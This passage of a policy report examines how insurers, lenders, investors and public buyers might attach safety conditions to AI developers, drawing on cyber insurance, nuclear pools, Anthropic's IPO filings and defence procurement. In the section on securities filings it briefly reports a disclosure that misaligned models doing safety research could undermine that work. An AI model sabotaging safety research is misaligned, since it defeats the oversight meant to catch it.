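Some of these insurers do set conditions. AIUC requires certification, and underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, ask customers how they govern AI before covering them. These conditions could make an AI customer-service agent more reliable. But as the worked example shows, a $50 million policy gives a developer almost no reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster.

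AI developers have little insurance. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. Both have reportedly considered creating a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company organise its reserves, but it does not give an outsider a financial reason to object to a risky release.

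### The nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Accidents that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody knows whether a failure was chance |
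| Maximum possible loss | A worst case it can afford | Bad code or advice could disrupt many companies |
| Average loss | Claims of a moderate size | Misinformation or regulatory fines can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar claims to calculate a price | There are few records, and companies use AI in very different ways |
| Information asymmetry | To know nearly as much as the customer | It can't easily verify how a customer controls its AI |
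| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises the price, which small companies may be unable to pay |
| Acceptable limits | Enough cover to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Paying for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Clear law | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

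CSIS gives two different lists of the criteria that AI fails outright, and only one includes loss frequency. Jia and colleagues rate AI worst on maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. They expect that in the medium term there will be enough claims to estimate loss frequency, but stress that their ratings are subjective.

The maximum loss is a problem because many customers may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of paying more than $20 million is below 0.2%. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million, but a $20 million reserve would cover only 2% of the claims if the flaw occurred.

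Average losses are hard to predict because similar failures can cost very different amounts. CSIS notes that false content from AI cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars when its chatbot misled a customer, and cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million when fraudsters used fake video of its executives.

Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. The survey measures interest, and it comes from an industry that would like to sell the cover. Companies that had suffered severe AI failures wanted cover most, which is a more useful finding. If an insurer can't tell those companies from safer ones, it has to charge everyone more, and the safer ones may then decide not to buy.

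### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and stolen data, was supposed to improve security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, recall that the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together in 2012 to help the market grow. The department hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and charge less to companies that took them.

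The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers priced their policies by a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. A company that spent heavily on security could pay the same premium as a careless competitor. A rise in ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Insurers also excluded some of the worst risks, such as attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure.

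Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat this. Loss records are scarce and quickly go out of date, and insurers competing for new customers would rather not pay for proper inspections. They conclude that rules set in advance, including compulsory tests, audits and incident reports, are the only viable way to change how companies protect their models.

Trout summarises a broader case from Abraham and Schwarcz's *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Insurers may underprice a risk to win customers, or help policyholders avoid liability with box-ticking exercises. Competition also discourages insurers from investing in a customer's safety, because a competitor that paid nothing for the work can offer that customer a lower premium the next year.

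Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved, and that they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some required controls, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that even crude premiums rise with a company's size and how widely it deploys its product, so they discourage reckless expansion, though not carelessness.

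Trout also points to cyber insurers' profits. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet insurers across the industry paid out only 32.4% of their premium income that year. Trout blames the later ransomware losses mainly on the pandemic. But an insurer can profit by charging enough and excluding the worst risks, even if its customers are hacked as often as before. The evidence for multi-factor authentication is more relevant, because it concerns what customers did. It suggests that insurers can spread a simple precaution that is easy to check, but judging whether a developer's safety work is good enough is much harder.

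In some ways, insurance has made it harder to learn from attacks. Trout acknowledges that insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but it also raised the chance of another hack.

### Nuclear plants, fire codes and oil tankers

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with those of the federal regulator. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated once every 20,000. Trout reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*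 that later accident data supported the insurers' estimate. But the federal government also licenses and inspects every plant, so the industry's safety isn't due to insurers alone.

Fire insurers had an easier job than AI insurers, because an inspector can see whether a house is made of brick or wood. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC founders Dattani and Kvist, credits Benjamin Franklin with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance instead of regulation. The law played a larger part later. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 to write safety codes, but those codes bind builders only when a state or city adopts them. Insurers encourage adoption by charging less where the authorities enforce the codes well.

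Oil tankers show how much power insurance can have when a business can't operate without it. Nearly every major oil port requires ships to carry insurance against spills and collisions, and turns away those without it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off this insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The insurers were obeying governments rather than judging the ships' safety.

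| Precedent | What AI has in common with it | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber insurance | Fast-changing technology, little data on losses, and many customers relying on a few suppliers | A single kind of policy in which insurers can build up expertise |
| Nuclear pools | A few large companies, rare but enormous accidents, and a shared reputation | Known sites, one national regulator, compulsory insurance and clear liability |
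| Fire codes | Harm that spreads to others, who also benefit from one owner's precautions | Long experience of losses, and precautions that an inspector can easily see |
| Tanker insurance | A few gateways, such as cloud hosts, that could check for cover | A rule that makes them check |

The shared reputation matters because one disaster could turn the public against every developer, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 turned it against nuclear power. But CSIS doubts that the nuclear model would transfer easily. A reactor accident happens in one known place, while a flaw in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, under many different regulators.

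### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* offers a two-step framework for deciding when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. It first asks whether companies already take too little care, because an insurer cannot improve on a company that takes the right amount. Trout finds several reasons to think that frontier developers take too little. They are racing for market share, their safety research helps competitors who didn't pay for it, and their founders tend to be overconfident. These problems are worst for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because developers already have a reason to avoid failing their own customers, which would lose them sales.

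The second step is to ask whether insurers can correct the problem. This depends on who buys the insurance, what risk it covers, what kind of insurer sells it and how the market works. Trout finds that specialists have had the best results, particularly mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders. A mutual's members share its savings and have a reason to watch one another.

Trout uses this framework to compare two possible laws.

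| | Broad and shallow mandate | Narrow and deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small product accidents | Named catastrophes, such as weapons or attacks on infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for the named catastrophes |
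| Captives | Allowed | Not allowed if they insure only their parent |

Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn about the other risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. The law would create a lot of paperwork but leave out the risks where insurance could help most.

Insurers may not sell enough cover to meet the narrow mandate. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. Probably none would sell cover above about $500 million, and a law requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refuse, the government could force insurers to offer joint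 cover, probably at a higher price, as American Nuclear Insurers does for nuclear plants.

In the worked example, lower premiums under the narrow mandate would not be enough to justify the safety work. Even if a $2 billion policy cost 10% of its limit and the work halved that premium, the developer would save $100 million on the premium and $50 million on its own expected loss, which together are half the cost of the work. The case for the mandate therefore depends on what the mutual does beyond setting premiums, such as inspecting its members and paying for research that they all use.

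A mutual insurer owned by a few developers might not be strict with them. Trout accepts that a monopoly insurer could prefer low standards if courts judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. In that case, raising the standard would expose every member to more claims. Making developers liable without proof of negligence would remove that incentive. Trout also takes seriously the worry that private supervision could discourage the government from building its own expertise.

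### Government backstops

A government can promise to pay losses that insurers can't. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for American nuclear plants. A plant's private insurance pays first. If that runs out, all the operators contribute, and the government is the backstop for both layers. Britain created a similar backstop for terrorism in 1993, and the United States did the same after the attacks of September 2001.

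The July report by AIUC and others sketched a version for AI, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. CSIS wants Congress to prepare such a scheme but hold it back until there is enough loss data to design it well. It also wants the law to define a qualifying AI catastrophe in advance. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to a $1.4 billion claim.

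A badly designed backstop could make the developer in the worked example less careful than it would be without insurance. Suppose private insurance covers the first $500 million of losses, a pool funded equally by five developers, including this one, covers the next $20 billion, and the government covers the remaining $79.5 billion for free. An accident would then cost the developer $4 billion, its share of the pool, instead of its full $10 billion in assets. The safety work would save it an expected $20 million on the pool and $2.5 million on its premium, less than half of the $50 million it saves when uninsured. The other four developers would save $20 million each, which gives them some reason to press it to be careful. Most of the benefit, about $400 million a year, would go to taxpayers.

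The government could instead charge for its layer according to the risk. Spending $300 million on safety work would then save the developer about $420 million. But the government would have to detect that the chance of disaster had fallen from 1% to 0.5%, and private insurers already find such changes difficult to measure.

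## Can lenders and investors attach safety conditions?

Unlike insurers, who pay after an accident, lenders and investors provide money up front, often years before a model earns anything, so they could withhold it until a developer agreed to safety terms. The terms they can ask for depend on when they deal with the company.

| Moment | Where the terms go | What a breach costs | When the investor or lender is strongest |
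|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | Investment agreement, sometimes with a board seat | A lawsuit, or a refusal to consent to later decisions | Before the money arrives |
| Share listing | Prospectus and company charter | Lawsuits over false statements | Before buying the shares |
| Loan or bond | Covenant | A higher interest rate or early repayment | Until the company repays |
| Shareholder vote | Resolution | Usually only embarrassment, since most US resolutions are advisory | At the annual meeting |
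| Public grant | Grant agreement | Loss of the next instalment | Before the last instalment |

A duty to disclose a danger is much weaker than a duty to act on it, because a company can describe the danger truthfully and then carry on as before.

### How a loan could carry a safety duty

Most covenants, the promises in a loan agreement, protect the lender's money. A borrower may promise to send audited accounts, for instance, or to keep its debts below some multiple of its earnings. A safety covenant could work the same way:

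1. The developer promises that an outside examiner will test each new frontier model before release.
2. Every quarter, an executive certifies that the developer has kept the promise.
3. If a test is missing, the developer has a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to put things right.
4. After that, the lender can waive the breach for a fee, stop lending, or declare a default and demand the whole loan back.

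A lender's threat to change the interest rate may be more believable than a threat to declare a default. Some companies already have loans whose rate depends on whether they meet an environmental target. According to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic credit line could exceed $10 billion ahead of IPO*, Anthropic was arranging a credit line of at least $10 billion in August 2026. If it borrowed $10 billion, a discount of 0.05 percentage points for testing its models would save it $5 million a year, several times the roughly $1 million that a moderately thorough audit might cost.

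But Anthropic doesn't need the $10 billion loan much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public, so it could repay the loan and be free of the covenant. The same covenant would have more effect on a developer that was short of money.

Lenders have a reason for caution that shareholders lack. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $300 billion and it owes a bank $10 billion. Rushing out a model has a 95% chance of adding $20 billion to the value of the shares and a 5% chance of making both the shares and the loan worthless. The shareholders expect to gain $4 billion. The bank receives the same interest however well the model sells, so it expects to lose $500 million and would rather the developer waited.

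But the bank is concerned only with its own $10 billion. It loses the same amount whether the failure does $50 billion or $1 trillion of harm to other people.

### The Equator Principles

Banks have attached conditions to loans before to protect third parties. In 2003, ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a shared set of environmental and social conditions for financing projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. The principles draw on the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies. They now apply to project finance for projects costing $10 million or more.

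The bank first grades the project by how much harm it could do. For a high-risk project, the borrower must assess the likely damage, consult the people affected and write a plan to limit the damage. An independent consultant reviews this work. The loan agreement requires the borrower to follow the plan, obey local environmental law and report at least once a year. If the borrower breaks these terms, the bank tries to agree on a remedy, and can declare a default if that fails. The people affected, such as villagers near a dam, cannot enforce the principles themselves.

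Scholtens and Dam, in *Banking on the Equator* (2007), compared banks that had adopted the Equator Principles with banks that had not. The adopters were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies, and their share prices did not fall when they announced they were joining. Scholtens and Dam concluded that banks used adoption to signal responsible conduct. Their study didn't measure the effects of individual projects, so it can't show whether adoption reduced the damage they did. Banks that were already careful may be the ones that sign, and the worst projects may borrow elsewhere. A better test would follow similar projects before and after their lenders joined, alongside projects whose lenders never did.

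The principles are also easy to leave. Four of the largest US banks, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, withdrew in 2024.

The principles could cover a large data centre, but they would deal with its land, water, pollution and neighbours rather than with the models trained there. The borrower may also be a property company that rents the building to an AI developer. The lease would then need a flow-down clause to pass any safety covenant on to the developer, and the property company might hesitate to put off its best tenant. To write such a covenant, banks would also need an agreed standard for testing models, as they had for dams.

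### What Anthropic's backers negotiated

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 made some of its financing terms public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. None of these terms is a safety covenant, and a revenue target gives Anthropic a reason to release models sooner.

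Earlier investors may have obtained more. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the listing, one of the company's seven directors was elected by holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy. A separate investors' rights agreement probably gave that director further powers. That agreement was not public, and it could contain a safety condition.

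People who bought shares in Anthropic's listing have little control. The company gives its founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Strategic business partners mostly hold shares without votes. This arrangement protects the board equally from shareholders who want faster releases and those who want slower ones. By Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

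According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders who want to sue to enforce the trust's terms must hold at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year and keep that share throughout the lawsuit. The class excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. If it made up two thirds of the company's $1.5 trillion value, the shareholders who sued would need stock worth $100 billion.

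Investors have another, cheaper route because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company sue to enforce that balance. But directors who made an informed decision, with no personal interest in it, will usually win unless no sensible person could have approved it. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

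Sharma suggests that investors instead ask for named people with authority to pause a release, enough money to sustain the delay, and penalties for managers who bypass the rules. One proposed exercise is to model a 90-day delay before approving a launch. The money matters because a developer's spending commitments continue during a delay. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that comes to about $11 billion every 90 days.

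### What the securities filings disclose

US companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing cover these risks. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

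Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and presenting Anthropic as a normal company. Whether or not he is right, the warnings don't oblige Anthropic to reduce any of the risks. They also help protect the company, because an investor who read about a danger can hardly claim that Anthropic hid it.

A filing can still reveal information that outsiders would otherwise get later or not at all. On 2 November, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI. In another amendment on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Meeting the threshold triggers extra safety rules, but these are the company's own and it can change them.

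Investors can, however, claim compensation for false statements. Sharma describes Anthropic's account of its release process, in which a specialist team checks each model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Suppose the company had never run those checks, and the shares fell by $5 when this came out. Buyers of the 825 million shares on offer could claim about $4.1 billion, while California's maximum fine for breaking a published framework is $1 million. This gives the company a strong reason to be accurate, but the money would compensate shareholders for the fall in price, and a company can lower its exposure by promising less.

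### Votes on AI resolutions

Shareholders of listed companies can propose resolutions at the annual meeting. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, gives the results at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

| What the proposal asked for | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate targets | 7.4% | 18.4% | 6.9% |
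| Assessment of risks from unethical use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | – | 10.2% |
| Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 3.7% | – | – |
| Advisory council on AI with a focus on workers | – | 0.001% | – |

None of these proposals would have required a company to test a model or delay a release. In the climate proposal, shareholders asked each company to "issue a report explaining how it will meet" its existing commitments (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). All three companies recommended voting against it. At IBM, an AI proposal won 2.4% of the vote, according to Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026).

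The figures understate support among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders control 52.9% and 60.8% of the votes, respectively. If the founders opposed the data proposal and every other shareholder voted, about 26% of the outside votes at each company supported it. That is a sizeable minority, but the proposal would have failed even without the founders' votes.

Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Investors' views may have changed less than these averages suggest, because the mix of proposals also changed. Support for the data proposal was almost the same in 2026 as in 2025, and support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell only from 20.1% to 18.4%.

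Shareholder proposals have become harder to bring to a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission's staff used to review companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot, but they largely withdrew from the process for 2026 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Four of the twelve proposals Amazon tried to exclude in 2025 still went to a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Across the US market, shareholders filed 275 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 482 a year earlier (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, 2026).

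Large investors can also publish their expectations of companies without proposing a resolution. Norway's sovereign wealth fund did this for AI in 2023, asking for accountable boards, transparency and sound risk management. A company that ignores such expectations breaks no agreement, although the fund can vote against its directors.

### Do investors want more safety?

A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every large company bears some of the harm that an AI developer does to the others. Suppose the fund owns 1% of a developer and 1% of the rest of the market, and that delaying a model for more tests would cost the developer $3 billion but save other companies an expected $5 billion in losses. The fund would lose $30 million on the developer and gain $50 million elsewhere, so it should favour the delay. A founder with all their wealth in the developer would oppose it.

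However, the fund also owns chipmakers, cloud hosts and businesses that want the new model. If the delay cost those companies $4 billion, the fund would lose $20 million overall and should favour the release. Injuries to people count in this calculation only if they reduce the value of a company. With 1% of the votes, the fund would also need other investors' support, and antitrust law may limit what investors can agree on.

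Venture investors have to compete for a place in the funding round, so a developer that wants $30 billion and has offers of $60 billion can turn away anyone whose terms are inconvenient. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, points out that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had already lowered Anthropic's score twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to 1.7. Weaker commitments did not stop the company from raising money, though the timing doesn't show that investors asked for the change.

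Investors have also used their power against a board that was trying to control a developer. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The investors had no formal control over the board but helped to reverse its decision. The reasons for the dismissal are still disputed, so this was not clearly a fight about safety.

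A listing could put similar pressure on OpenAI's current structure. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI could not sell shares at a good price and asked state attorneys general to loosen their October 2025 agreement with the company.

Anthropic's listing is mild evidence that investors will accept some limits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less. But the shares sold for $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. However, nobody knows what investors would have paid for shares in an ordinary company with the same business, and they may have expected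 the limits to cost them very little.

### Conditions on public and development money

Public funders have more freedom to set conditions, because they don't need to make a profit and the recipient may have no other source of funding. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) looks to development banks and philanthropic funders to require independent evaluation of AI in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, where regulators often don't. It found that no major funder of important AI systems there requires it. It also counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems in a decade, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard both work with Eticas, which carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required more of them.

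Much less money goes to overseeing AI than to building it. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, of which about $21 million, less than half of one percent, is for oversight and governance.

Funders have shown they can do more. In 2020 the Inter-American Development Bank had Eticas screen AI projects seeking money to expand during the pandemic, and later made the screening a permanent internal tool. The bank also commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. The audit, published in 2021, found gaps in the protection of patients' data.

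Such conditions mostly affect the deployer and the builder of a particular system. A ministry that uses a frontier model through a contractor has little influence over how the developer trained it. But an evaluation can find serious faults in the system itself. Eticas audited a model that one Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk of harm, and found that in practice it detected poverty. The model also often scored children whose data it had not been trained on. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. A grant condition would therefore need to require publication as well as the audit.

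## Has purchasing power changed suppliers' conduct in other industries?

Most safety conditions on AI purchases are too new to have had a measurable effect, but buyers in other industries have set conditions for decades. Researchers and inspectors have studied the results in green building, defence cybersecurity, card payments, DNA synthesis and clothing factories. Buyers changed the conduct of some suppliers, but had the least success when they relied on suppliers to report on themselves.

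### Green building in California

In the 2000s, some Californian cities began requiring new municipal buildings to meet LEED, a standard from the nonprofit US Green Building Council. LEED awards points for features such as low energy and water use, and outside reviewers check the evidence before certifying a building. The cities' policies applied only to their own projects, so private developers could ignore them.

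*Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether city policies of buying green buildings also led private developers to build green, though the policies did not require them to. Residents of these cities may already have wanted green offices, so a simple comparison with other cities could exaggerate the policies' effect. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched cities that had a policy with similar cities that did not, and followed them over time. They also used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a policy's effect from other causes, such as local tastes. They found that the policies increased private use of LEED, a green building standard, and led local suppliers to invest in green building expertise.

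NBER's summary of the research, *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*, stresses that the policies did more than create demand for particular products. The investment in expertise helps explain why. Suppose LEED training costs an architecture firm $20,000 and each green project adds $5,000 in profit. If the firm expects only two private clients to want LEED, it won't pay for the training. Three additional municipal projects would raise the extra profit to $25,000, enough to justify the training. Private clients can then hire an architect who already knows the standard.

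The study measured use of the standard, not the energy that buildings saved. LEED also gave private developers something they could advertise to tenants.

### Self-reported security at defence contractors

Since 2017 the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard with 110 security requirements. Contractors usually score their own compliance. A company that meets every requirement scores 110 and loses one, three or five points for each one it misses, so the lowest possible score is −203.

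Inspectors found that many contractors were not doing what their contracts required. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) assessed nine companies from a sample of larger contractors and found deficiencies at all nine. The deficiencies included weak passwords and unfixed known vulnerabilities. The Pentagon's contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding a contract, and did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. These samples are too small to show how common serious failures were across the industry, but they give little reason to think that a contract clause was enough.

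LOGZONE, an Alabama defense contractor, gave its own cybersecurity a perfect score of 110 in October 2021, but government assessors scored it at −170 in 2024 (DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026)). The company agreed to pay $507,144, about twice what the government counted as restitution, to settle False Claims Act allegations (the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*). It did not admit liability.

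That payment would not deter many companies if the chance of an inspection were low. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) reported that the Pentagon's assessment centre had examined 357 organisations by October 2024, and estimated that 8,350 medium and large companies would need an outside assessment. Inspectors had therefore reached at most about 4% of those companies. If a company could save $400,000 by neglecting its security, and had a 4% chance of an inspection that cost it $500,000, its expected penalty would be only $20,000. The possibility of an employee reporting the fraud could raise the risk, but the company might still save more than it expected to lose.

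### The certification the Pentagon suspended

The Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019 to move away from self-reporting. After complaints about the first version, it published a simpler one in 2024. CMMC mostly checks security requirements that contractors already have to meet:

1. The Pentagon states the required level in its invitation to bid.
2. At the lower levels, the company assesses itself. If it handles more sensitive information, it hires an accredited outside assessor, and government staff assess the most critical work.
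3. A company that falls slightly short can get conditional approval, but must fix the remaining problems within 180 days.
4. Without the required status, the company cannot win the contract.
5. A flow-down clause applies the requirement to subcontractors that handle the same information.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and mainly required self-assessments. The next phase, due to start a year later, would have introduced widespread outside assessment. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended it, citing "prohibitive compliance costs". Self-assessments and some government inspections continue. A companion memo told officials to remove the outside assessments from invitations to bid and from existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

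The costs were significant, especially for small businesses, which make up about three quarters of the Pentagon's contractors. The Pentagon had estimated that a small company would pay about $102,000 for a first outside assessment, including preparation and about $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $594,000. But CSIS points out that critics sometimes confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard. Much of the cost was therefore for security that contractors had already promised to provide.

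Large contractors made the burden worse. CSIS found that they increasingly demanded the higher level from small subcontractors whose current work did not require sensitive information, in case later work did. A flow-down clause can therefore extend a requirement to companies that don't need it, because the company passing it on avoids a risk and the subcontractor pays for compliance.

The Pentagon also might not have had enough assessors. By late 2025 there were 92 approved assessment organisations, with 633 certified assessors. The 8,350 medium and large companies alone would have needed about 2,800 assessments a year, or 30 for each organisation. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials said they could waive the requirement if necessary, but GAO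 warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose.

Another audit raised doubts about the assessors too. A summary of the audit, *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*, reports that some assessment organisations won approval without formally showing that they had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on the team.

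The Pentagon's need for suppliers seems to have been the plan's main weakness. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a Pentagon memo calling CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. A buyer that urgently wants more suppliers can't easily turn away those that fail a test.

In October, a task force outlined possible reforms (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). *CMMC Pause*, by the cybersecurity company Hive Systems, says the options included clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other standards and a narrower restart of outside assessment. It describes them as recommendations without a new deadline. The Pentagon had received 997 responses to its request for comments. Its chief information officer told DefenseScoop that more than half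 favoured the pause, while the assessors asked how contractors would now prove their compliance.

Nobody yet knows how much outside certification would have improved security, because the phase that relied on it never began. But some contractors had already volunteered for assessment, and in a survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of them said they had passed on the first attempt. The other 37% presumably learned of a problem that self-assessment had missed or left unfixed.

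*Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a paper by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless proposes cybersecurity purchasing rules as a model for AI. It credits those rules with spreading good practice. It recommends reserving costly audits for riskier systems, using outside auditors because the government lacks staff, and leaving the final decision with the government. The record of defence contractors supports these recommendations better than it supports the claim that the rules spread good practice.

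### Card payments

Shops that take card payments have to follow the 12 main requirements of PCI DSS, a security standard that Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies created. A card company usually makes the standard part of its contract with a shop's bank, and the bank makes it part of its contract with the shop. If thieves steal card details, the card company can fine the bank, which can pass the fine on to the shop. In principle, the bank can also stop processing the shop's payments, which few shops could survive. Large shops need an outside assessment every year, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire.

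Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, has published the share of organisations that met every requirement when its assessors checked.

| Year | Fully compliant |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 7.5% |
| 2013 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | 20% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |

The early figures come from eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) and Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment*. Information Security Buzz's *Payment Security Compliance Drops For The First Time In Six Years* (2018) reported the peak and the first fall. Verizon's *Payment security compliance declines* (2019) and *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) reported the next two falls. Full compliance recovered to 43.4% in 2020, according to a later edition of Verizon's report.

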